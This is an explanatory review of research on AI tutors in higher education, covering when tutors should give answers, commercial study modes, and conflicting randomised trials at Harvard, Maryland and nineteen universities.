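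The Socratic tutor started the conversation after every mistake, without waiting for a question, and that feature may still be worth copying. *Turning Errors into Successes* contrasts this with a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools, where students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. University students may be no quicker to ask for help.

### Making students start without the tutor

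A course can also delay access to the tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested this in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* with 334 students in a laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin. The students had 25 minutes to study an economics textbook excerpt for a multiple-choice test that paid a small amount for each correct answer. One group had only the text. Another could also use a GPT-4 tutor, grounded in course material, for the full 25 minutes. A third group got the tutor after ten minutes of reading.

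Fischer and colleagues expected the delay to help because students who turn to AI too early might skip the reading. They cite an experiment in high-school mathematics in which practising with unguided GPT-4 lowered students' scores on a later exam taken without it.

Students who had to wait for the tutor scored 0.21 standard deviations below those who had it throughout. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 above the text-only group, which is not a significant difference. The paper's abstract calls the gap between the two tutor groups significant, but its p-value is 0.066, so the experiment is better evidence that the delay did not help than that it did harm.

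The chat logs point to a possible reason the delay did not help. Students with free access still read for an average of 5.7 minutes before their first question, and then asked more as they went on. Those who had to wait asked many questions as soon as the tutor became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues suggest that confusion had built up during the enforced reading, whereas students with free access could clear it up at once.

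Students' own beliefs would have been a poor guide. They thought it best to read for about 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor. Students who had to wait for the tutor were also about as confident in their test results as those with free access.

The two experiments are compatible because they held back different things. The Socratic tutor waited until a participant had tried a problem, which gave it an error to work on. In Berlin, the wait ended after ten minutes, whether or not the student had understood anything. A student puzzled by a sentence on page two gains little from waiting. The Berlin study used a short, clear text and tested students immediately, so it provides little evidence about learning over a whole term.

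What students ask for may matter more than when they ask. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave some of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College access to AI tools, including ordinary ChatGPT, while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it. Access raised scores on an unaided test a week later. The gains lasted among students who mainly had ChatGPT explain things and faded among those who had it write for them. But the second group was only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and students chose how to use the tool.

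### Cheaper and more expensive models

*FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) compared several AI tutor set-ups on 50 invented school-level questions, half of which called for guidance instead of a direct answer. Qwen3-8B, a cheap model, gave weak guidance in 18 cases, gave the answer away in seven and left its reply incomplete in six.

Xu designed FairTutor to get better results at low cost. A cheap model plans and drafts a reply, then scores the draft against a teaching rubric. Depending on the score, the system sends the reply, has the cheap model rewrite it, or passes the question to the more expensive GPT-5. FairTutor's replies contained one case of weak guidance, three of giving the answer away and two factual errors. The system passed 18% of the questions to GPT-5 and cost about 28% as much as using GPT-5 for all of them.

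GPT-5 on its own scored highest overall, but it gave answers away and left some replies incomplete. Xu does not report how often, so we don't know how much the cheap and expensive models differ in giving answers too early. GPT-5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own replies, although a second judge, DeepSeek-V4, ranked the systems in the same order.

The counts also depend on what the judge treats as a failure. One of the questions was whether the Sun is a star, a planet or a moon. The cheap model said it is a star, and the judge marked it down for giving the answer immediately and for a false statement about the Sun's motion. FairTutor gave a hint about objects that make their own light and asked the pupil to choose, which earned 4.70 out of 5. But a pupil who only wants to know what the Sun is might reasonably call that over-scaffolding.

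### Study modes in commercial chatbots

The makers of three leading chatbots now offer settings that guide students instead of answering directly. Anthropic introduced Learning mode in April 2025, at first for universities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) describes it as guiding students' reasoning with questions such as "How would you approach this problem?" Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reports that the company later made it available to everyone.

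OpenAI followed in July 2025 with study mode for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode combines questions, hints and quizzes, and presents information in sections to avoid overwhelming students. It works through system instructions, which OpenAI acknowledged causes some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. The company planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models later.

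Google's version, Guided Learning, came out in August 2025 and builds on the company's LearnLM training (Heymans, 2025, *Guided Learning in Gemini*). Its system instructions tell the model to ask about ambiguous requests and to lead students to a homework answer instead of supplying it (Meares, 2025, *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*).

There is little independent evidence about these modes. *TeachLM* (2025) reports on dozens of manual conversations with all three, in which the modes often gave away answers, responded poorly to confusion and tended to be verbose, so a study mode can still overload students. The researchers call their assessment informal and give no failure rates. They were also developing their own teaching model, and the companies have since replaced the tested models.

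Outside software could not connect to the study modes, which made large, repeatable tests difficult. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that nobody had yet evaluated the modes systematically in live classrooms. In March 2026, *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini both followed an ordinary Socratic prompt well, but it still listed a test of their study modes as future work. A university that recommends a study mode is therefore relying mainly on the company's own description.

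Students also have to cooperate. They can switch off ChatGPT's study mode mid-conversation, so it withholds answers only from students who leave it on. Northeastern University's *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* advises students to describe their own attempt. For example, instead of asking for the derivative of sin(x)cos(x), a student might write that they think they need the product rule but don't know how to apply it.

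### Official guidance on answers in stages

The UK Department for Education calls for tutors to reveal information in stages, or "progressive disclosure", in its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026. Under the standards, a product should start with hints or partial steps and gradually add detail. It should ask learners for input before it gives answers or explanations, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives solutions more freely should take extra effort or a teacher's approval. Exceptions should apply only in specific cases, such as reviewing prior knowledge.

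The department wrote these standards mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges in England, so they do not set rules for university tutors. A university could still use the idea of stages to limit how much a student has to take in at once.

Copying the standards word for word would be riskier. They call for the learner's input even before an explanation, so the first-year student who asks what a p-value is might first have to say what they already understand. They also set no limit on the number of hints, so a tutor could meet them and still give too much support.

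### A rule for when to tell

The evidence suggests a simple rule, which a lecturer could adapt for a system prompt:

| Situation | What the tutor should do |
|---|---|
| The student wants a fact, a definition or information about the course | Answer at once, with at most one follow-up question |
| The student does not understand a text or lecture | Explain briefly, then ask one question to check |
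| The student asks for help with a practice problem but shows no attempt | Ask for a first step |
| The student's attempt contains an error | Ask one question or give one hint about that error |
| Two or three hints have not helped | Give the answer, explain it and offer a similar problem |
| The student is short of time | Explain directly, but for graded work use a similar example |

Under this rule, the tutor answers "What is a p-value?" with the coin example, but responds to "What is the p-value in question 3?" by asking for the student's first step.

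The advice on practice problems has the most support, because the Socratic tutor asked for an attempt and then worked on one error at a time. The Berlin experiment supports explaining a text as soon as the student is confused. Neither experiment tested a tutor that refuses to supply a definition, so the case for answering factual questions at once is based on common sense and the definitions in EduWild's codebook.

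Giving the answer after repeated failure also has support, but the right number of hints is unknown. The Socratic tutor gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies, and the researchers did not try other limits. In EduWild, the median conversation contained three student messages, so most students would leave before reaching a limit of six. The two or three hints in the table are a guess based on how long students stay.

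The evidence on deadlines is indirect because no study described here tested students facing a real one. Socratic practice took nearly twice as long as the alternatives, so a student with half an hour left before an exam would cover about half as many problems. The group that saw only correct answers did worse on the practised skills but no worse on the other problems, which makes a direct answer after an attempt a reasonable second best when time is short.

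Students may also learn to exploit the rule. Someone who types "I'm stuck" three times, or invents a deadline, gets the answer without trying. The tutor can require a new attempt each time, but the language model then has to judge whether each attempt is genuine. For graded work, a solved example of a similar problem is safer because the student still has to apply the method.

The model may also apply the rule inconsistently if the rule is only in its system prompt. In the experiment with the Socratic tutor, software counted the replies and changed the model's instructions after the sixth. A lecturer who can only write a prompt has to rely on the model to keep count and change its approach. The lecturer can check this by playing a student who keeps getting the same problem wrong and noting how many hints the tutor gives before it explains the answer.

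## Have AI tutors improved learning in randomised university trials?

Three randomised trials have tested whether university students learn more with an AI tutor, and their results conflict. Harvard students learned much more from an AI tutor than from a class. At the University of Maryland, students got lower grades in courses that offered an AI tutor. In a trial at 19 universities, exam scores rose when lecturers designed AI tools for their own courses.

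### Effect sizes in standard deviations

The trials used different tests, so the researchers report their results in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average, and the effect size is:

effect size = (average with the tutor − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose students average 65 points on an exam without the tutor and 69.5 with it, with a standard deviation of 15. The effect size is 4.5 / 15 = 0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, this effect moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile, while an effect of −0.3 SD moves them down to about the 38th.

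Effect sizes allow comparison across marking scales, but the tests themselves still differ. A short quiz on the lesson a student has just finished can show a large effect, whereas a final grade also reflects months of other work. For comparison, Li and colleagues, who ran the trial at 19 universities, cite a median gain of 0.10 SD across randomised trials in schools and an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning in undergraduate science and mathematics.

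### Harvard: a tutor in place of a class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the Harvard trial, run in 2023 with 194 students in a large undergraduate physics course. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with the tutor while the other covered the same material in an instructor-led active-learning class. The groups swapped in the second week, when the topic was fluid flow. Because the same students took part under both conditions, a difference in ability between the groups could not easily distort the result.

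The tutor ran on GPT-4. Its system prompt told it to get students to do the thinking and to keep replies brief to manage cognitive load. But the researchers found that a prompt could not reliably guide students through problems with several parts, so they built the software to take students through the parts in order, as the instructor did in class.

The researchers also put complete step-by-step solutions into the prompt, so the model did not have to work out the physics itself. This helps with accuracy and lets the tutor compare a student's attempt with the correct solution. In a survey, 83% of students rated the tutor's explanations as good as or better than those of the human instructors in the class.

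Students took a short test before and straight after each lesson. The median score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI lesson, so the gain was more than twice as large with the tutor (1.75 points against 0.75). The class had about 60 minutes of teaching. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, although 30% took longer than an hour. Students who spent more time did not score higher.

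Kestin and colleagues estimated the tutor's advantage at 0.63 SD after adjusting for students' earlier physics results. Some students scored too high for the test to register all they had learned, and a method that allows for this gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 SD. Students also felt more engaged with the tutor (4.1 out of 5, against 3.6) and more motivated (3.4 against 3.1), but did not enjoy the lesson significantly more.

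These are very large effects, and several features of the trial help to explain them. The AI lessons included videos and let students work at their own pace, so they differed from the class in more than the chat. The analysis also includes 174 tests taken after the class but only 142 after the AI lesson. If less motivated students were more likely to skip the AI lesson, the measured gap is somewhat too large, although adjusting for earlier results should remove part of that error.

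The trial had no long-term test, so it is unclear how long students kept their advantage. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), has a more cautious abstract than the preprint, with "significantly more" in place of "more than twice as much". It also concerns learning from single lessons.

The trial also didn't test whether students would choose to use a tutor, because the researchers scheduled the at-home sessions and supervised them over Zoom, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Kestin planned to test the tutor for a whole semester, and told KQED that it seemed to help with basic homework problems but not with advanced ones.

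Kestin also doubted that current AI was good at anything that requires knowing a lot about a person, such as what a student has already learned in class or which comparison would make sense to them. The tutor in the trial hardly needed that knowledge, because every student was at the same point in the same course and the researchers had largely set the level in advance by choosing the problems and writing the solutions. It is harder to pitch answers at the right level when students can ask anything at any time of the term.

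### Maryland: a tutor that few students used

The University of Maryland tested its own tutor before making it available to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the provost, Jennifer King Rice, requested the study and co-authored it. The university therefore had more reason to hope for a good result than a bad one, so the researchers were unlikely to be looking for harm.

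In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, in courses across the sciences, social sciences, humanities and education. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, and randomly chose 15 of the 30 to add the tutor to their course websites while the other 15 taught as usual. According to the University of Maryland's call for participants, *AI Pilot Research Study*, at least two instructors of a course had to agree before the researchers assigned them.

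The tutor, called the Virtual Study Assistant, ran on GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials the instructor selected. By default it answered directly, but it also had a mode that guided students towards the answer. Using the tutor was optional.

The table shows the estimated effects of having access to the tutor, based on sections of the same course.

| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
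| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Page views on the course website | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 SD |
| Recorded participation (discussion posts, assignments and quizzes) | −0.90 SD |

A fall of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. A newer version of the study, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, puts the fall in grades across all courses at 0.29 SD. That estimate is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual, stricter 5% level. Homework scores fell or did not change.

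The researchers also classified students' requests: about 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11.3% concerned practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. A student who asks only for explanations gives the tutor little information for choosing a level, so many of these answers may have been too general or too advanced. The researchers do not report how well the answers suited the students, and they caution that the categories are not direct evidence that students let the tutor do their thinking.

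### The dispute over the Maryland result

The education professor Brendan Bartanen praises the study's random assignment but considers many of its main claims unsupported (*AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, October 2026). His main objection is that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had only one session. Most of the use came from one or two science courses and clustered around exams.

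A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, their average loss would have to be about:

0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD

A loss of that size would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Even if every user had lost a full standard deviation (SD), the students who never opened the tutor would need to have lost about 0.25 SD to account for the drop. For recorded participation, the same division gives 6 SD, which is not credible. Either having the tutor available changed the behaviour of students who did not use it, or something other than the tutor caused much of the drop.

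The tutor's presence could have had such an effect. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, an opinion piece on the study by the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026), suggests that a tutor on the course website made AI use seem more expected or permissible. Students might then have turned to ChatGPT instead of doing the work. Instructors might also have changed their teaching once students had a tutor. Setting fewer online quizzes, for instance, would lower recorded participation for the whole class.

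Chance is another possible explanation, because grades depend heavily on the instructor and the trial had only 30 instructors. If average grades varied between instructors with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, two groups of 15 instructors would differ by 0.2 SD or more about 7% of the time, even if the tutor had no effect. The comparison within the same course uses fewer instructors, so chance differences would tend to be larger. Significance tests are supposed to allow for this, but they are less reliable with so few instructors.

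Some instructors may also have left the trial. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a description of a conference session about the study, lists over 40 instructors and 3,000 students, while the paper reports 30 and 2,379. The larger figures may have been planned numbers, but if instructors dropped out after random assignment, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

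Bartanen also objects to calling the treatment tutoring. Only two instructors ended the term with the guided mode switched on, so most students who used the tutor got direct answers to one-off questions. Liu, Sweet and colleagues acknowledge this and say their findings apply to the tutor as the university set it up, not to AI tutoring that offers more guidance.

The researchers do not appear to have published a direct reply. The newer version of the paper adds "access" to its title and concludes that a tutor "may reduce" engagement, where the earlier version had "may displace". Both changes fit Bartanen's point that the trial tested the offer of a tutor rather than its use, but it is unclear whether the critique prompted them.

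Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the University of Maryland is still holding off on making the tutor more widely available. The university's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* advises instructors to use the tutor as a structured supplement to course materials, problem-solving and office hours, and not as a replacement for them.

### Nineteen universities: tools designed by instructors

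The largest trial, by Li and colleagues, tested multiple AI tools. They asked instructors to design tools for their own courses and randomised when the instructors could introduce them. The trial ran for three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026, with 7,200 students, 42 instructors and 55 classes in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and data analysis.

The researchers matched classes by subject and level, then randomly assigned each to use its tools at once or to wait at least one term. Instructors described their planned tools before they knew their group. Both groups got technical help, workshops and sample instructions for tutors. Many instructors built their tools on a platform the researchers had developed with Google.

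The researchers measured learning with exam scores and compared how much each class's results changed from its own past results, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose two similar statistics classes usually average 65 points. This term, the class with new AI tools averages 71 and the class without them averages 66.5. The first class improved by 6 points and the second by 1.5, so the estimated effect of the tools is 4.5 points, or 0.3 SD if the standard deviation is 15.

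The tools varied widely. Li and colleagues sorted them by teaching purpose in 30 of the classes, and the average class combined three purposes.

| Purpose | Classes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the way around the course | 25 | Explains concepts and answers questions about deadlines and policies |
| Socratic coaching | 19 | Guides students through practice problems and withholds the final answer |
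| Study tutoring | 18 | Writes practice exams that put tested concepts in new situations |
| Role-play | 8 | Plays a client who questions the student's model |
| Simulation | 8 | Bargains with AI agents that students have built |
| Reflection and personal relevance | 6 | Connects course concepts to a student's career plans |
| AI literacy | 5 | Gives students AI work in which to find errors |

Several instructors tried to prevent answers that were too long or a poor fit. One prompted the tutor to discuss quiz solutions by asking questions "instead of blurting out three paragraphs". Another wrote a prompt of two to three pages to keep the tutor from using terms or symbols the course did not use.

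A third instructor gave the tutor summaries of recorded lectures so that it would explain topics the way the class did. For example, the formula for how long a satellite will keep working can use either the time between failures or its inverse, the frequency of failures. Students who looked it up elsewhere sometimes found the version the course did not use. Both versions are correct, but a student who sees the unfamiliar one the night before an exam may not realise that.

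One instructor gave up on a chatbot because it kept answering the questions meant for class discussion, even after the instructor rewrote the prompt several times.

### What the nineteen-university trial found

Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers analysed individual students (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they analysed whole classes (0.02 to 0.51). Gains of this size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th to 63rd percentile. The intervals are wide, so the true gain could be anything from negligible to larger than the usual benefit of active learning.

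The researchers detected no change in engagement (−0.07 SD for individual students) or in satisfaction on course evaluations (−0.11 SD). They measured engagement with whatever data each class had, such as attendance, homework completion or time on the course website, so they could have missed a real change in one kind of engagement.

The learning result is stronger because it rests only on supervised, in-person exams, in which students could not use AI. It covers 44 runs of a class with 4,768 enrolled students. The researchers left out another 23 runs, mostly because the curriculum, the instructor or the exams had changed, or because students might have been able to use AI in the exam. They added the rule about AI use after registering their plan, and it removed ten runs. The rule makes sense, but deciding during a study which classes count makes the result a little less trustworthy.

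The researchers excluded two runs from the main analysis because the instructor hardly used the tools or never launched them. In one run, the instructor judged the tool's answers too inaccurate and had no time to improve them. Excluding such cases could make it look easier than it is for instructors to build a good tutor, but the results were similar when the researchers included both runs.

The people who ran the trial also had a stake in it. More than 30 of the paper's authors teach at the participating universities and are credited with recruiting participants, designing AI tools and preparing student data. They had to choose their exam measures before they knew their group, which made it harder to pick a flattering one. But many instructors wrote their own exams, and an instructor with a new practice tool could unintentionally set questions that resembled its exercises more closely than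 earlier years' questions did.

About 41% of students in the classes with AI answered a survey, and those who thought the tools had improved the course outnumbered, by 16 to 1, those who thought the tools had made it worse. Respondents most often praised the extra practice (49.2% of 1,414 informative comments), followed by help with understanding and problem-solving (33.0%) and the fit with the course (23.2%).

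About a fifth of the students who suggested improvements asked for clearer or deeper explanations. Requests for more frequent use of the tools and for harder, more varied practice were slightly more common. The explanations thus had a good deal of room for improvement, even though exam scores rose on average in the trial. A tutor may help a class without explaining things very well, perhaps because practice matters more. Better explanations might also have raised scores further, and a survey can't show which is true.

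### What could reconcile the results

The three trials differed in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Harvard | Maryland | Nineteen universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of tutor | One tutor that led students through problems | One tutor that answered directly by default | Each instructor's own tools |
| Use | Scheduled and supervised | Optional, and 15% used it at least once | Varied from optional to required |
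| Compared with | An active-learning class | The same or a similar course without the tutor | Similar classes still waiting for their tools |
| Measure | Short test straight after the lesson | Final grade | Supervised exam |
| Effect on learning measure | +0.63 SD | −0.29 to −0.37 SD | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |

Tutor design is the most appealing explanation. The two trials with gains mostly used tools that guided students or gave them practice, and Li and colleagues note that most instructors required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Similarly, in the high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), a version of the chatbot that gave hints largely avoided the harm that unguided GPT-4 did. But so few Maryland students used the tutor that the trial provides little evidence about how direct answers affect learning.

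Grounding a tutor in course materials does not seem to guarantee a gain by itself either. The Maryland tutor was grounded this way, and so was one in *Interact More, Learn More?*, a randomised trial in an introductory marketing course. The trial found no significant effect on students' interest, confidence or performance, and students who used the tutor more often did no better on these measures.

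Required use probably explains part of the difference. The Harvard students were scheduled to use the tutor. In the nineteen-university trial, one instructor found that students ignored optional tools unless they earned bonus points or needed them for a class requirement. Another found that students used the tool much less than expected for weekly assignments because they already had AI tools of their own that were good enough. Students at Maryland could also use their own AI tools, whether or not their course had the new tutor. The comparison groups in these two trials therefore had access to AI too, and the trials measured what a course tutor adds to whatever students already use.

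Low use also makes it harder to interpret the positive result, a gain of roughly 0.3 SD averaged over the whole class. Li and colleagues interviewed 25 instructors, and 13 described use as uneven. If only half the students had used the tools and only they had benefited, their average gain would have been about 0.6 SD, roughly what Harvard students gained on a test straight after the lesson.

Some of the gain may have come from the instructors rather than the tutor. Designing a tutor forces a lecturer to think about where students go wrong, and four of the 25 instructors said they had used chat logs to find out what students were struggling with. Any improvement to the lectures would also have helped students who never opened the tutor. A university that buys a ready-made tutor may therefore not get the same gain.

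A tutor can also displace other study. At Maryland, students with access submitted less and joined fewer discussions, and those who used the tutor were more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. The nineteen-university trial's interval for engagement (−0.35 to 0.20 SD) rules out a drop close to Maryland's 0.90. Six of the trial's 25 instructors did notice students relying on them less, for example by sending fewer emails, but exam scores rose. Asking instructors fewer questions is therefore not in itself a sign of harm, especially if most of those questions were about deadlines.

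Time spent reading may be easier to protect. In the Berlin laboratory experiment by Fischer and colleagues, the tutor did not reduce the time students spent reading, but students working at home weeks into a course can avoid the reading more easily than those in a 25-minute laboratory session.

The trials also measured learning differently. Final grades often include credit for homework, quizzes and participation. If Maryland's did, students who skipped online quizzes would have got lower grades without necessarily knowing less, so lower participation may explain some of the fall in grades. A supervised exam measures what students know more directly, but it can miss other skills a course teaches, such as carrying out a long project. The Harvard test covered only the lesson students had just finished.

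### Effects on different groups of students

An average can hide harm to some students, and of the three main results, only the Maryland trial's is broken down by student group. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students (those whose parents did not complete a degree) as for other students, both in the full sample and in the sections of the same course.

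This finding deserves attention, but it has the same weakness as the main one. Students used the tutor so little that it is hard to see how it could have caused large losses in either group. Liu, Sweet and colleagues also found little evidence overall that effects differed between groups, and when researchers compare many groups, one large difference can easily arise by chance. Differences in the instructors' marking or course requirements could also have affected first-generation students more, for example if they had less time for optional work.

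Hispanic students were more likely to use the tutor than White students. Students with better high-school grades generally used it less than those in the bottom quarter, although not all of these differences were statistically significant. If this pattern holds elsewhere, the students most exposed to a tutor's faults are those with the least background to cope with a long or overly technical answer, and they also stand to gain most from a good explanation.

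Li and colleagues combined results from courses whose students ranged from first-degree to master's level, and say their trial was too small to separate the effects of different settings or tools. A university that adopts a tutor can check for unequal effects itself by comparing the exam results of first-generation and other students before and after the tutor is introduced. It would need several classes to do this reliably, because a single class may contain only a few first-generation students.

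### Why the trials cannot isolate length or depth

None of these trials varied the length or depth of the tutor's answers while keeping everything else the same, so they do not show how either affects learning. At Harvard, students got brief replies together with prepared solutions, a fixed sequence of steps, videos and control over their own pace. The brief replies may have been essential to the gain or may have contributed nothing, and the trial did not include a version of the same lesson with longer replies, such as 400 words, to test this.

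The Maryland trial, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, is even less informative on this point. It compared courses with and without a tutor, and most students with access never read a reply. The nineteen-university trial could estimate only the combined effect of 33 types of tool, including some that held a conversation throughout a case study and others that asked one quiz question at a time.

The harness experiment had no learning test, and the StudyChat analysis had no random assignment. Sharmin and colleagues call for an experiment on answer length, which could run in a real course because software can give students in the same class different versions of a tutor while the lecturer, exam and marking stay the same.

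Such a trial would still need many students. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.2² ≈ 390

Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, the median effect in randomised school trials, would take about 1,570 students in each group. The nineteen-university trial was large enough to detect this, but only if students used the tutor. If 15% did, as at Maryland, a difference of 0.2 SD among users would shrink to 0.03 SD across the class, and detecting that would take more than 17,000 students in each group. A university that wants to test whether shorter answers teach better would therefore first have to make the tutor part of the course, for instance as a weekly graded exercise.
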